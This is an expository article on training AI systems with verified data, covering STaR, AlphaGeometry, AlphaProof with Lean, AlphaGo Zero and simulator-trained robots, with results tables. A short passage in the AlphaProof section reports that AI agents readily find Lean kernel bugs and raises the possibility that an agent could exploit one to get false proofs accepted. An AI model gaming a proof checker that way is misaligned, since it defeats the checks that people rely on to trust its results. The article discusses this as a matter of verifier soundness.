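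That guarantee covers only the training problems. Accuracy on these kept rising with each round, but most of the improvement on new MATH problems came in the first round. The largest model scored 41.0% after two rounds and 41.9% after three. A single round with three times as many solutions gave 40.3%, so repeating the rounds helped a little. On APPS, which has only 2,342 training problems, the second round made the model worse on new problems. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting. They also found that the model learned more from its own correct solutions than from human-written ones, even when both sets had one solution per problem.

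Costello, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Think, Prune, Train, Improve*, kept the training set at 2,000 examples per round so that any progress could not come from more data. They measured the pass@1 and pass@20 of a small model, Gemma2-2B, on 500 GSM8K problems.

| Gemma2-2B | pass@1 | pass@20 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.9 | 76.0 |
| After round 1 | 52.5 | 83.0 |
| After round 2 | 56.0 | 83.0 |
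| After round 3 | 56.9 | 83.2 |
| After round 4 | 57.6 | 83.2 |
| One round, no filter | 45.1 | 71.6 |

The last row isolates the filter's contribution. Training on the same number of unfiltered solutions raised pass@1 by only 3 points and lowered pass@20 by more than 4. With the filter, pass@20 rose by 7 points in the first round and then stopped rising, while pass@1 continued to improve. Some of the gain in both measures may come from learning to format answers correctly, since the test required an exact match. Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger model from Meta, went from 78.6% to 91.5% in one round.

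Faulty reasoning in the kept solutions may be one reason the gains stop. In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues first fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on problems and solutions written by GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They then had this model solve the same problems and trained a fresh copy of the base model on its correct solutions. This worked as well as doubling the number of problems from the stronger models. But when they held the problems fixed and kept adding correct solutions, the error rate on new problems stopped falling, and on GSM8K it eventually rose.

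They attribute this to wrong or irrelevant steps in some correct solutions, which a student trained on those solutions learns to treat as part of the method. For example, suppose 4 apples and 3 pears cost $25, and 7 apples and 6 pears cost $49. Doubling the first equation and subtracting the second shows that an apple costs $1. Adding the two equations gives 11x + 9y = 74, where x is the price of an apple and y the price of a pear. This step is valid but useless, and it often leads the model into mistakes. A solution that includes it but still reaches the correct answer passes the filter.

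To test this, Setlur and colleagues inserted steps that usually led to wrong answers into solutions, while keeping the final answers correct. The student trained on these solutions did worse than the teacher that had written them, even though every solution had passed the verifier.

The remedy was to use the wrong attempts too, and to judge them step by step. The value of a step is the probability that the model will reach the right answer if it continues from there. A developer can estimate this by sampling several continuations and checking each against the answer key. Training the model away from the step where an attempt goes wrong helped as much as having eight times the original data. Unfiltered data did harm in the Gemma2-2B experiment because the student learned to imitate the wrong solutions instead of avoiding them.

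*FAPO* (2025) finds faulty reasoning in 20% to 40% of attempts that reach the correct answer, across several models. It reports that rewarding these flawed attempts speeds up learning at first but later keeps the model using unreliable methods.

### In what sense the student surpasses its teacher

STaR clearly produces a single-attempt gain. The trained GPT-J is right far more often than the original on all three tasks.

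The evidence for a coverage gain is weaker. Zelikman and colleagues did not test how many problems the original GPT-J could solve in repeated attempts. Arithmetic is the most suggestive case, because the original model almost never added five-digit numbers correctly, and the loop without hints progressed from shorter sums to longer ones. The ReST-EM model beat its starting point at every number of attempts that Singh and colleagues tried, though the gap was typically largest at one attempt. Gemma2-2B solved more problems within 20 attempts after training, but fine-tuning it on 6,000 human-written solutions raised its pass@20 further, to 85.6%, while its pass@1 reached only 44.0%. Twenty attempts are also too few to show what a model cannot do, which is central to the dispute over large-scale RLVR. None of these results is a frontier gain; on CommonsenseQA, for example, people score 89% and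 STaR scored 72.5%.

The model writes its own rationales, but STaR checks their final answers against an outside source. People wrote the answer keys for CommonsenseQA and GSM8K, and a program computed the answers to the addition problems. The amount of outside information is small. A choice among five options carries at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, so the key to all 9,741 CommonsenseQA training questions is less than 3 kilobytes. GPT-J fine-tuned on answers alone had the same key and scored 60.0%. STaR scored 12.5 points higher by using the key to select among rationales that the model could already write, with or without a hint.

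## AlphaGeometry: training data derived by a symbolic engine without human proofs

AlphaGeometry is a Google DeepMind program that proves theorems in plane geometry. Unlike STaR, it needs neither a model that already succeeds occasionally nor problems with known answers. Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, generated 100 million theorems with their proofs and trained a small language model on them from scratch. They did this because very few human geometry proofs exist in a form that a computer can check.

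The proofs came from a symbolic engine, a program that applies fixed rules of inference and is not trained. One part applies geometric rules of the form "if X, then Y". The other converts statements about angles, ratios and lengths into linear equations and combines them. Given a − b = b − c and a − d = d − c, for example, it derives b = d. The two parts run alternately until neither can add a new fact, usually within seconds, and the engine then lists every fact it can derive from the figure. But it can only derive facts about points that are already there. Many olympiad proofs depend on an extra point, called an auxiliary point, and there are infinitely many possible ones.

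### From a random figure to a training example

AlphaGeometry's engine fails to prove that a triangle ABC with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C when the figure contains only the three corners. Adding D, the midpoint of BC, makes the proof mechanical. BD equals DC, AB equals AC, and the triangles ABD and ACD share the side AD, so they are congruent and their angles at B and C are equal.

Thinking of D is the hard part for anyone who starts from the theorem. The data generator avoids it by working in the opposite direction:

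1. Build a figure from randomly chosen construction steps. Suppose it happens to contain a triangle with AB = AC, the midpoint D of BC, and a point E where the perpendicular from B meets AC.
2. Run the engine to list everything that follows. One of the many facts is that the angles at B and C are equal.
3. Trace this fact back to the premises its proof used. The proof needs AB = AC and the point D. It doesn't need E, so E drops out.
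4. Compare those premises with what it takes to state the fact. The statement needs only A, B and C, so D is auxiliary, and the generator moves it out of the problem and into the proof.

The training example now gives the triangle and the goal, and its proof begins by constructing the midpoint of BC. In general, if P is the set of premises that a proof uses and Q is the part of P needed to define the objects in the conclusion, the auxiliary constructions are P − Q, which Trinh and colleagues call the dependency difference. The method works because it produces the solution before the problem, just as multiplying two primes gives a factoring problem with a known answer.

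Some traced proofs still contain unnecessary points, so the generator tries discarding each subset of the auxiliary points and reruns the engine to check whether the conclusion still follows.

Trinh and colleagues ran this process on 100,000 ordinary processors for 72 hours, starting from nearly a billion random sets of premises. It produced about 500 million examples, or 100 million after they removed duplicates. Only 9 million of these had an auxiliary construction. The longest proof had 247 steps, but just 0.05% of the proofs were longer than AlphaGeometry's average proof on the olympiad problems later used to test it. None of those olympiad problems appeared in the data.

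The language model had 151 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The published settings imply that training took roughly 5 × 10^21 arithmetic operations, about half the level at which monitoring would start under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues.

### How the model and the engine share the work

AlphaGeometry first runs the engine on the problem as given. If the engine can't prove the goal, the language model suggests one construction, such as "D is the midpoint of BC". The engine adds the point and derives everything it can from the larger figure. If the goal still isn't among the results, the model adds another point, and so on for up to 16 rounds. The program explores many sequences of constructions at once using beam search, keeping the 512 most probable at each round and sampling 32 continuations of each. Because the engine makes every deduction, a useless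 suggestion wastes time but shouldn't lead to a false proof.

The test set, IMO-AG-30, consists of 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) since 2000, all of which AlphaGeometry's formal language can express. Based on contest scores, an average gold medallist would solve 25.9 of them and an average silver medallist 22.9.

| System | Problems solved (of 30) |
|---|---|
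| Geometric rules alone | 7 |
| Full engine (rules and algebra) | 14 |
| Engine, with points suggested by GPT-4 | 15 |
| Engine, with points from hand-written heuristics | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry without pretraining | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry without fine-tuning | 23 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

The heuristics were 18 rules of thumb from earlier geometry programs, run on 250 parallel workers for an hour and a half to match AlphaGeometry's computing. "Pretraining" here means training on all 100 million proofs, and "fine-tuning" further training on the 9 million with auxiliary points. A model trained only on the 9 million solved four fewer problems than the complete system. Proofs that add no points evidently still help, probably because the value of a new point depends on what the engine can do with it. The system solved 21 problems when trained on a fifth of the data, and also 21 when the beam size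 was cut from 512 to 8.

In *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) rebuilt every part of the system. The new training set had about 300 million theorems, half of them with auxiliary points, and the random figures were up to twice as large. The engine ran more than 300 times faster. Several language models based on Google's Gemini searched in parallel and shared the facts the engine had proved along the way. AlphaGeometry 2 solved all 30 of the earlier problems. On a set of 50 covering all IMO geometry from 2000 to 2024, it solved 42. The first version solved 27, the new engine alone solved 16, and an average gold medallist would solve 40.9.

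For 26 of the 50 problems, the symbolic engine needed auxiliary constructions, and AlphaGeometry searched for them by trying many points. Using only the language model's most probable suggestions, without a search, solved two of the 26. Drawing 32 varied samples solved nine.

### Who the teacher is

AlphaGeometry's language model had no stronger model to copy and no human proofs to learn from. Human knowledge still entered through the engine's rules and the set of construction steps, which includes standard ones such as taking a triangle's centroid. The engine is the obvious candidate for the teacher, since it produced the proofs. It solves 14 problems alone and 25 with the language model's help.

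In one respect, this is a clearer coverage gain than any in the STaR experiments, because the engine is deterministic and its pass@k is 14 out of 30 for every k. But the gain requires both the language model and the engine. The model learned the one thing the engine cannot do and still depends on the engine for the rest. When Chervonyi and colleagues tested whether their language models could write whole proofs without the engine, most of the individual steps were valid, but the models could not complete a proof.

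The data generator also included a random sampler, which in the example had put D into the figure before the engine ran. If the teacher is the sampler and the engine together, then the teacher does add points, but at random. Testing whether the student surpassed this teacher would require comparing the model's suggestions with random points on the same problems, and Trinh and colleagues did not report such a test.

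### Data that are correct by derivation

STaR uses an answer key to discard wrong attempts after the model has written them. AlphaGeometry's generator derives each statement from earlier ones by a rule, so it discards examples only if they are redundant. With filtering, the kept data contain a larger share of errors as the problems get harder. A derived theorem is as reliable after 200 steps as after two, provided that the rules and the code are sound.

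These data count as verified because the engine's rules determine what can enter the training set. But the process leaves no rejected attempts, so a legal definition that required a filtering step would exclude them.

In the strict information-theoretic sense, the data contain nothing beyond the rules, the list of constructions and some random numbers. But they gave the model the results of about 7 million processor-hours of derivation.

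The training proofs are guaranteed to be correct only if the symbolic engine is sound. In *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025) checked AlphaGeometry's published proofs and found an error in the one for the first problem of IMO 2020. One step assumes, without proof, that three points lie on a line. They suspect a programming mistake, and count AlphaGeometry's score as 24. If the engine that generated the training data had the same fault, it could have repeated the error in many examples.

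### How much of the gain came from the trained model

One challenge came from Wu's method, an algebraic technique from the 1970s. It turns a geometry problem into polynomial equations in the coordinates of its points and checks whether the conclusion follows from them. For the isosceles triangle, put B at (0, 0), C at (1, 0) and A at (x, y). The condition AB = AC becomes x² + y² = (x − 1)² + y², which simplifies to 2x − 1 = 0. The angles at B and C are equal if y/x = y/(1 − x), or y(1 − 2x) = 0, which follows from 2x − 1 = 0. The proof needs no midpoint or insight, but on harder problems the polynomials can become too large for a computer's memory.

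Trinh and colleagues reported that Wu's method solved 10 of the 30 problems. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, reran it on a laptop and solved 15, even though they could not translate four of the problems into the format their software required. Fourteen of the 15 took less than five seconds. Wu's method and AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine together solved 21 problems without any trained model, and Wu's method alone solved two that AlphaGeometry had missed. AlphaGeometry's lead over Wu's method therefore falls from 15 problems to 10, and its lead over the combination is four. These results are weaker evidence about the trained model, because Wu's method proves theorems differently, using algebra, and its success doesn't show that the points the model added were unhelpful.

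Duan and colleagues challenged the need for the model. They wrote their own engine, which solves 15 of the 30 problems alone and 25 with auxiliary points added at random. They then built HAGeo, which computes coordinates for the figure and looks for coincidences, such as a point where three lines meet or a midpoint that lies on a circle. It picks among these points at random and tries again if the engine fails, up to 4,096 times. HAGeo solved 28 problems without a neural network.

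They also assembled 409 olympiad problems with difficulty ratings. AlphaGeometry solved 43.3% of them, random points solved 49.9%, and HAGeo solved 64.3%. The model had no advantage on the harder problems either. AlphaGeometry and random points each solved 15 of the 114 problems rated from 4 to 6 on a seven-point scale.

The comparison favours HAGeo in some ways. Its engine is more than 20 times as fast as AlphaGeometry's, so it can test more points in the same time. It can also recognise that two points with different definitions are the same point, which AlphaGeometry's first engine could not do and which Chervonyi and colleagues consider crucial for hard problems. AlphaGeometry also ran on the 409 problems with a beam of 16 instead of 512 so that it would fit on one machine. Duan and colleagues did not try random points with AlphaGeometry's engine or the trained model with their own engine,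 so their results don't show how much of the difference comes from the engine.

Other groups have kept the engine the same and compared different sources of points. Li, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Euclid-Omni*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 100,000 synthetic problems and paired it with the Euclidea engine. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search*, did the same on a much larger scale with a system called TongGeometry. The table shows how many of the 30 problems each engine solved with and without added points.

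| Engine | Alone | Source of the added points | With added points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry | 14 | hand-written heuristics | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 14 | trained model | 25 |
| HAGeo | 15 | random choice | 25 |
| HAGeo | 15 | coincidences in the figure | 28 |
| Euclidea | 16 | GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Flash, untrained for the task | 17 |
| Euclidea | 16 | trained model | 22 |
| AlphaGeometry 2 | 15 | trained models | 30 |
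| TongGeometry | 18 | trained models | 30 |

The Euclidea rows are good evidence that a model learns something useful from derived data. With the same engine, a small model trained on such data solved five more problems than two much larger general models. TongGeometry's trained models also made a large difference on 225 problems from a wider range of olympiads. Its engine solved 101 alone and 183 with the models, whereas AlphaGeometry went from 74 to only 102. TongGeometry did have some human guidance, because its generator used statistics from 196 olympiad problems. The 225 test problems came from the same pool, but none of them appeared in its training data.

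Neither study compared its trained model with choosing points at random, which is the comparison needed to show that the model surpassed the sampler that generated its data. It is well established that an engine with a trained model beats the engine alone, and that the model chooses better points than an untrained language model or a fixed list of rules. But the 11 problems that AlphaGeometry added to its engine's score are weak evidence that the model surpassed the sampler, because blind guessing with a faster engine added 10. Much of the gain may come from adding points and using an engine that can check each attempt within seconds.

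The amount of data also seems to matter less than the original result suggested. *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes InternGeometry, a language model that works with a symbolic engine. It solved 44 of the 50 IMO problems, two more than AlphaGeometry 2, after training on 13,000 examples.

Applying the method to another field requires formal definitions, a way to sample random premises, an engine that derives their consequences, and a procedure for tracing each result back to its premises. Trinh and colleagues expect that building the engine will require deep expertise in each new field. Much of mathematics has software that can check a finished proof, which AlphaProof relies on, but no engine that can list all the consequences of a set of premises in a few seconds.

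## AlphaProof: reinforcement learning against a proof checker

AlphaProof, another Google DeepMind program, works in algebra, number theory and other fields that have no engine like AlphaGeometry's. It finds proofs by trial and error and learns from the ones that Lean accepts. Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs precisely enough that a computer can check every step. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, calls Lean the most popular such language among mathematicians and uses it mainly for Mathlib, its large shared library of checked mathematics.

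### What Lean's acceptance guarantees

A proof in Lean starts from a goal, which the author works on with commands called tactics. Suppose the goal is to prove that 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2 for every whole number n. The induction tactic replaces it with two goals: prove the formula for n = 0, and prove that if it holds for n, it also holds for n + 1. After each tactic, Lean returns either the remaining goals or an error. Once no goals remain, a small program called the kernel checks the whole proof against the rules of Lean's logic. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes the kernel as the component every proof has to pass. As long as the kernel is sound, a faulty tactic can waste time but can't get a false theorem accepted.

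Lean is therefore a much stricter verifier than an answer key, and f in the purity formula is close to zero. If f were one in a billion and a model succeeded only once in a million attempts, 99.9% of its accepted proofs would be correct.

But the kernel has had bugs. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents are very effective at finding them. Lean now comes with four additional kernels, two of which have computer-checked proofs that their checking method is sound. Breitner, who built one of those two, has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a kernel bug without explicit instructions. The software around the kernel can also fail. Kripner and Straka (2026), in *NanoProof*, found that the interface between their prover and Lean sometimes accepted invalid proofs, so they exported every proof and rechecked it separately.

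Even a perfect kernel can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives the example of writing Fermat's Last Theorem as "aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n ≥ 3". Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 makes this statement false. A statement that is weaker than intended is more dangerous, because it may have an easy proof, which Lean will accept.

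### Training on 80 million translated problems

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof's network, which has 3 billion parameters. Given the current goals, the network suggests tactics and estimates how much work remains. The researchers first trained it on a data set of 300 billion tokens, and the published settings imply that it went through this data about 50 times.

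They then fine-tuned the network on 300,000 examples from Mathlib, each pairing a position in a human-written proof with the proof's next tactic. This stage took only 500 training steps. Afterward the network could prove some theorems by itself, which it needed to do to learn by trial and error.

AlphaProof also needed problems to practise on. People have written millions of mathematics problems in ordinary language but relatively few in Lean. Automatic formalization, in which a model translates ordinary mathematics into a formal language, can supply more. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) traces the idea to earlier work in which translated statements improved a prover for Isabelle, another proof assistant. Google DeepMind fine-tuned a version of its Gemini model to translate about 1 million problems. This produced formal statements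 without proofs, about 80 million of them according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026).

Mistranslations matter much less in training than they would to a mathematician who wants to know whether a particular theorem is true. Any well-formed statement is a valid exercise, even if it isn't the problem a person wrote. The statement may be false, as in the Fermat example, so AlphaProof spends half its attempts trying to disprove the statements it is given. The network can learn from a disproof of the faulty Fermat statement because the disproof is correct mathematics.

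A component called the matchmaker selects which statements to attempt. It gives full weight to statements the network sometimes proves, a tenth to those it hasn't settled after several attempts, and a thousandth to those it proves reliably. Statements that AlphaProof has disproved are dropped. The search budget for a statement starts at 250 simulations per attempt and grows by 17% after each failure, reaching the maximum of 16,000 after 27 failures.

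### How the search finds proofs

The network's first suggestion is often wrong, so AlphaProof explores a tree of possible proofs. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *REAP*, describe an open prover modelled on AlphaProof that chooses which tactic to explore next by a score of this form:

γ^(t−1) + c · P · √N / (1 + n).

Here t is the estimated number of tactics the proof still needs, counting this one, and γ is 0.99 in AlphaProof. P is the probability the network assigns to the tactic, N is the number of visits to the current position, n is the number of times the search has tried the tactic, and c sets how much the search explores. The first term is 1 for a tactic that seems to finish the proof and 0.83 for one that seems to begin a 20-step proof. The second term is larger for tactics that have a high P and that the search has rarely tried.

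Each simulation follows the highest scores to a position the search has not explored. The network proposes tactics there, Lean runs them, and the search discards any that produce an error. The search then updates the estimates along the path. If a tactic splits a goal into independent parts, as induction does, every part needs a proof, and the search prioritizes the part that looks hardest.

When Lean accepts a complete proof or disproof, its positions and tactics become training data. The network learns to suggest those tactics immediately and to predict how many steps remain. The improved network helps the search prove harder theorems, and the cycle repeats. This is expert iteration in its original sense, with the network running thousands of search simulations as the teacher and the network alone as the student. AlphaProof has both search and a proof checker, whereas STaR had only an answer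 key.

The store of recent training examples held up to 60 million pairs of positions and tactics, 200 times as many as the human-written set. Mathlib examples still made up 10% of the network's training data during this stage.

Kripner and Straka's rough estimates imply that all this took at least 10^25 arithmetic operations in total, ten times the level at which the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would prohibit a training run.

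### Learning from variants of a single problem

If the network never proves a theorem, it has no accepted proof of it to learn from. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof therefore uses test-time reinforcement learning, in which it continues to train while working on one problem. It generates many variants of the problem and runs the same loop of search, checking and training on them. Rute (2024) relays examples from DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli, who said the program might try the statement only for even numbers, only for rational numbers, or only for numbers below some limit. By training on proofs of the easier variants, the network learns techniques it may need for the original.

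Hubert and colleagues report how often AlphaProof solved past problems from the IMO and the Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates. The first two columns show results for the trained network with search only, and the last two show results with test-time learning added. The budgets are per problem. A TPU is one of Google's AI chips.

| Subject | Search, 2 TPU-minutes | Search, 12 TPU-hours | Test-time learning, 50 TPU-days | Test-time learning, 500 TPU-days |
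|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO algebra | 44.8% | 53.1% | 67.9% | 72.6% |
| IMO combinatorics | 11.2% | 13.5% | 17.6% | 20.3% |
| IMO number theory | 38.6% | 61.3% | 70.3% | 75.7% |
| Putnam algebra | 26.9% | 41.2% | 48.7% | 61.5% |
| Putnam analysis | 40.1% | 43.0% | 51.8% | 64.3% |
| Putnam geometry | 4.3% | 39.5% | 30.0% | 35.0% |
| Putnam linear algebra | 16.5% | 16.7% | 27.8% | 38.9% |
| Putnam number theory | 27.2% | 39.5% | 57.6% | 66.7% |

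Linear algebra gives the clearest evidence that test-time learning does something that search can't. Raising the search budget 360-fold added 0.2 percentage points, and test-time learning then added 11 points. But test-time learning used 50 TPU-days, 100 times the largest search budget in the table, so part of the gain may come from the additional computing. Per tenfold increase in computing, test-time learning added more than extending the search did in five of the eight subjects. It added less in IMO number theory and Putnam algebra. In Putnam geometry it scored below search alone, perhaps because there were few problems.

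This is better evidence of a coverage gain than STaR provided, because the student solves problems that its predecessor failed to solve with a large search budget. A comparison against 50 TPU-days of search alone would make the evidence stronger. The table doesn't show how much the main training contributed, because every column starts from the fully trained network.

### The 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad

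Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports the results of using AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together on the six problems of the 2024 IMO.

| Problem | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Algebra | AlphaProof, up to three days |
| 2 | Number theory | AlphaProof, up to three days |
| 3 | Combinatorics | Unsolved |
| 4 | Geometry | AlphaGeometry 2, 19 seconds |
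| 5 | Combinatorics | Unsolved |
| 6 | Algebra | AlphaProof, up to three days |

Two prominent mathematicians gave all four solutions full points, for a total of 28 out of 42. That was in the silver-medal range, one point short of gold, which 58 of the 609 contestants won. Only five contestants solved Problem 6. But AlphaProof took much longer than the contestants, who had two sessions of four and a half hours each, and during that time it also trained on variants of the contest problems.

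People translated the six problems into formal language by hand, so the result didn't depend on the automatic translator. Four of the problems asked contestants to find an answer, such as all pairs of numbers with some property, and then prove it. Lean can check a proof only once the statement includes the answer. According to a passage of the Nature paper quoted in *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (2025), a thread on the Lean community's forum, the researchers had another model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, generate hundreds of candidate answers, which included the right one for all four problems. Problem 5 was among the four, so AlphaProof failed on it even with the correct answer available.

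AlphaProof relied on people for the original million problems, Mathlib, the 300,000 starter examples and the contest translations. The proofs of the 80 million practice statements came from its own search rather than from people, and Lean's checks determined which ones the network learned from. The resulting system did better than earlier AI systems on past competition problems, as Nature Asia (2025) notes, but was still behind the best young mathematicians.

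### Open provers trained in the same way

Other groups have since built provers that need much less computing. Wang and colleagues trained Reaper-1, which has 1.7 billion parameters, through five rounds of search and training on about 25,000 competition problems. The training data from these rounds consisted of proofs that Lean had accepted. The table compares Reaper-1 with other open models on miniF2F, a set of mostly competition problems, and on PutnamBench, a harder set. Each system had 32 attempts per problem, but the amount of computing per attempt can vary widely.

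| System | Parameters | miniF2F | PutnamBench (of 660) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover-RL | 1.7 billion | 76.6% | – |
| Reaper-1 | 1.7 billion | 79.9% | 21 |
| Pythagoras-Prover | 4 billion | 86.1% | – |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 7 billion | 75.6% | 9 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 8 billion | 84.6% | 25 |

Reaper-1's size is a little misleading because a separate model with 8 billion parameters finds relevant Mathlib theorems for it. Together, versions saved at different points in training solved 81.1% of miniF2F, slightly more than the final version alone. As training progressed, Reaper-1's proofs used fewer steps, set up more intermediate results and did more work within each step.

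The search-and-training rounds took 60 days of computing on a single A100, an Nvidia AI chip. At the chip's maximum speed, that would be about 1.6 × 10^21 operations, a sixth of the draft agreement's threshold for monitoring. This figure excludes the original training of Qwen, the model on which Reaper-1 is based. Kripner and Straka trained NanoProof from scratch rather than starting from an existing model. It solved 50.8% of miniF2F within 16 attempts, and its reinforcement learning took 45 hours on eight graphics processors plus two machines running Lean.

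Strong results no longer require training a specialised prover. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that scored 30 points at the 2026 IMO, enough for gold. The system wrote its proofs in ordinary language, without a formal prover, and relied on language models to judge them.

### Machine-checked proofs of open problems

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) reports that a Google DeepMind system solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem, and proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. The full system can call on AlphaProof, according to *DeepMind AI system explores research-level mathematical problems* (Zhang Jiaxin, 2026). But a basic agent, in which a general language model wrote proofs and revised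 them using feedback from Lean, solved the same nine Erdős problems, though it cost more on the hardest ones. AlphaProof's specialised training was evidently not essential for these results.

Announcements of solved problems usually leave out the failures. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) measures the success rate on 68 open Erdős problems chosen for their interest and difficulty. Five AI systems had a budget of $300 per problem to settle them in Lean. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the other four solved none.

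The most important machine-checked result so far is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with the company's model Claude and released it on November 20, 2026, as about 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly the statement of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, which experts had examined. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, also confirmed that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms.

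Checking that the formal statement had the intended meaning was easy in this case because the statement was already in Mathlib. It takes more work for other results. Of about 290 papers that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, Xena found that around 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but anyone who counted every accepted file as a proof of its paper's main theorem would have been wrong about one time in eight.

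The Riemann hypothesis proof is a frontier gain for a mathematician and a model working together, because nobody had proved it before, but it is not direct evidence that verified data produced the gain. Lean checked what Claude wrote, and it would have accepted the same proof from a model that had never trained on Lean-checked proofs. For AlphaProof, Reaper-1 and NanoProof, the developers have published how they used accepted proofs in training. Anthropic and OpenAI do not appear to have disclosed whether Claude or GPT-6 Astra trained on Lean-accepted proofs, or how much such data contributed. It would be surprising if they had used none, given how well the method works in smaller models.

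Proofs written by a model can also become training data. Mathlib has 2.5 million lines, according to de Moura, and Anthropic's AI-written proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has more than 13 million. Line counts exaggerate how much mathematics these files contain. Rubinstein also checked a version of the Riemann hypothesis proof with only 76,000 lines. Still, a developer who trains on published proofs like these uses verified data without running a prover, or even Lean.

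## Play judged by the rules of a game, and programs judged by tests

The board game Go offers the clearest comparison between learning from people and learning from a verifier. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A short program can work out the winner without error. DeepMind's program AlphaGo first learned from the moves of human experts. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. In 2017 DeepMind published a successor, AlphaGo Zero, which began with random moves and learned only from games against itself.

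Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a network that takes in the board and produces a probability p for each move and a value v that predicts who will win. Before each move, a search runs 1,600 simulations with the network's help and arrives at better probabilities, π. At the end of the game, the rules give the result z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then reduces

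(z − v)² − Σ_a π_a log p_a,

plus a small penalty on large parameters. The first term improves the prediction of the winner. The second, a sum over the possible moves a, teaches the network to pick immediately the moves that the search took longer to find. As in AlphaProof, the search is the teacher and the network is the student. No filter discards the lost games, because an accurate record of a loss also improves the value estimate.

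### Human moves against self-play

Silver and colleagues trained a second network with the same architecture to predict human moves, using games from the KGS Go server. On positions from professional games, it predicted the professional's move 54.3% of the time, compared with 49.0% for the self-play network after three days of training. But the self-play network became the stronger player within the first 24 hours. A larger self-play network trained for 40 days was stronger still, and it predicted only 51.3% of the professionals' moves. As in the argument from the loss, a network trained to predict human moves gets a worse score when it favors a better move over the one the human played.

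This comparison favoured self-play because the KGS games came from amateurs and were fixed in number, while self-play produced 4.9 million games in three days. A network trained on a large collection of professional games might have kept its lead for longer.

After 72 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. After 40 days, it won 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning algorithm but started from human games and also relied on hand-designed features of the board. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) attribute the program's strength to no longer being constrained by the limits of human knowledge.

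Master had already beaten the strongest professionals 60–0 in online games, so AlphaGo Zero achieved a frontier gain. Verified data must have produced this gain, because the network had nothing else to learn from.

Much of AlphaGo Zero's strength still depended on search. On the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games, the full program rated 5,185 and its network alone 3,055. The network (the student) never caught up with the network plus search (its teacher), but each improved network made the next search stronger. After 40 days, the network alone was almost as strong as the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015, which rated 3,144 with search.

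### Simulators of the physical world

The rules of Go define winning, so a program that wins under them has really won. A physics simulator only approximates the world. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) describes the difference between simulator and world as many smaller gaps, each caused by a physical mechanism that the simulator doesn't reproduce accurately. A robot that succeeds in the simulator may therefore fail on the real task, which makes the simulated success a false positive.

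*Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (Yu, Huey and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the danger with a robot arm reaching for a light bulb. A barrier stands in the way, but the simulator doesn't include it. Reinforcement learning in the simulator finds the fastest route, which goes straight through the place where the barrier stands, so the real arm hits the barrier.

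Their remedy limits what the robot can learn. They first trained a robot hand to imitate real demonstrations of eight tasks, such as grasping and pouring. The controller turns random numbers into movements, so it can produce many movements in the same situation. They then froze it and used reinforcement learning in a simulator to train a second network that chooses the numbers, with a reward only for success at the task. The full method also allows small corrections to each movement, but otherwise the robot can only make movements that the original controller could already produce. Average success on the real tasks rose from 37.8% to 89.9%, compared with 59.5% for the best alternative method.

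The method produces this large single-attempt gain by raising the probability of good movements the controller could already make. The simulator's feedback was useful because Yu and colleagues limited how freely the robot could act on it.

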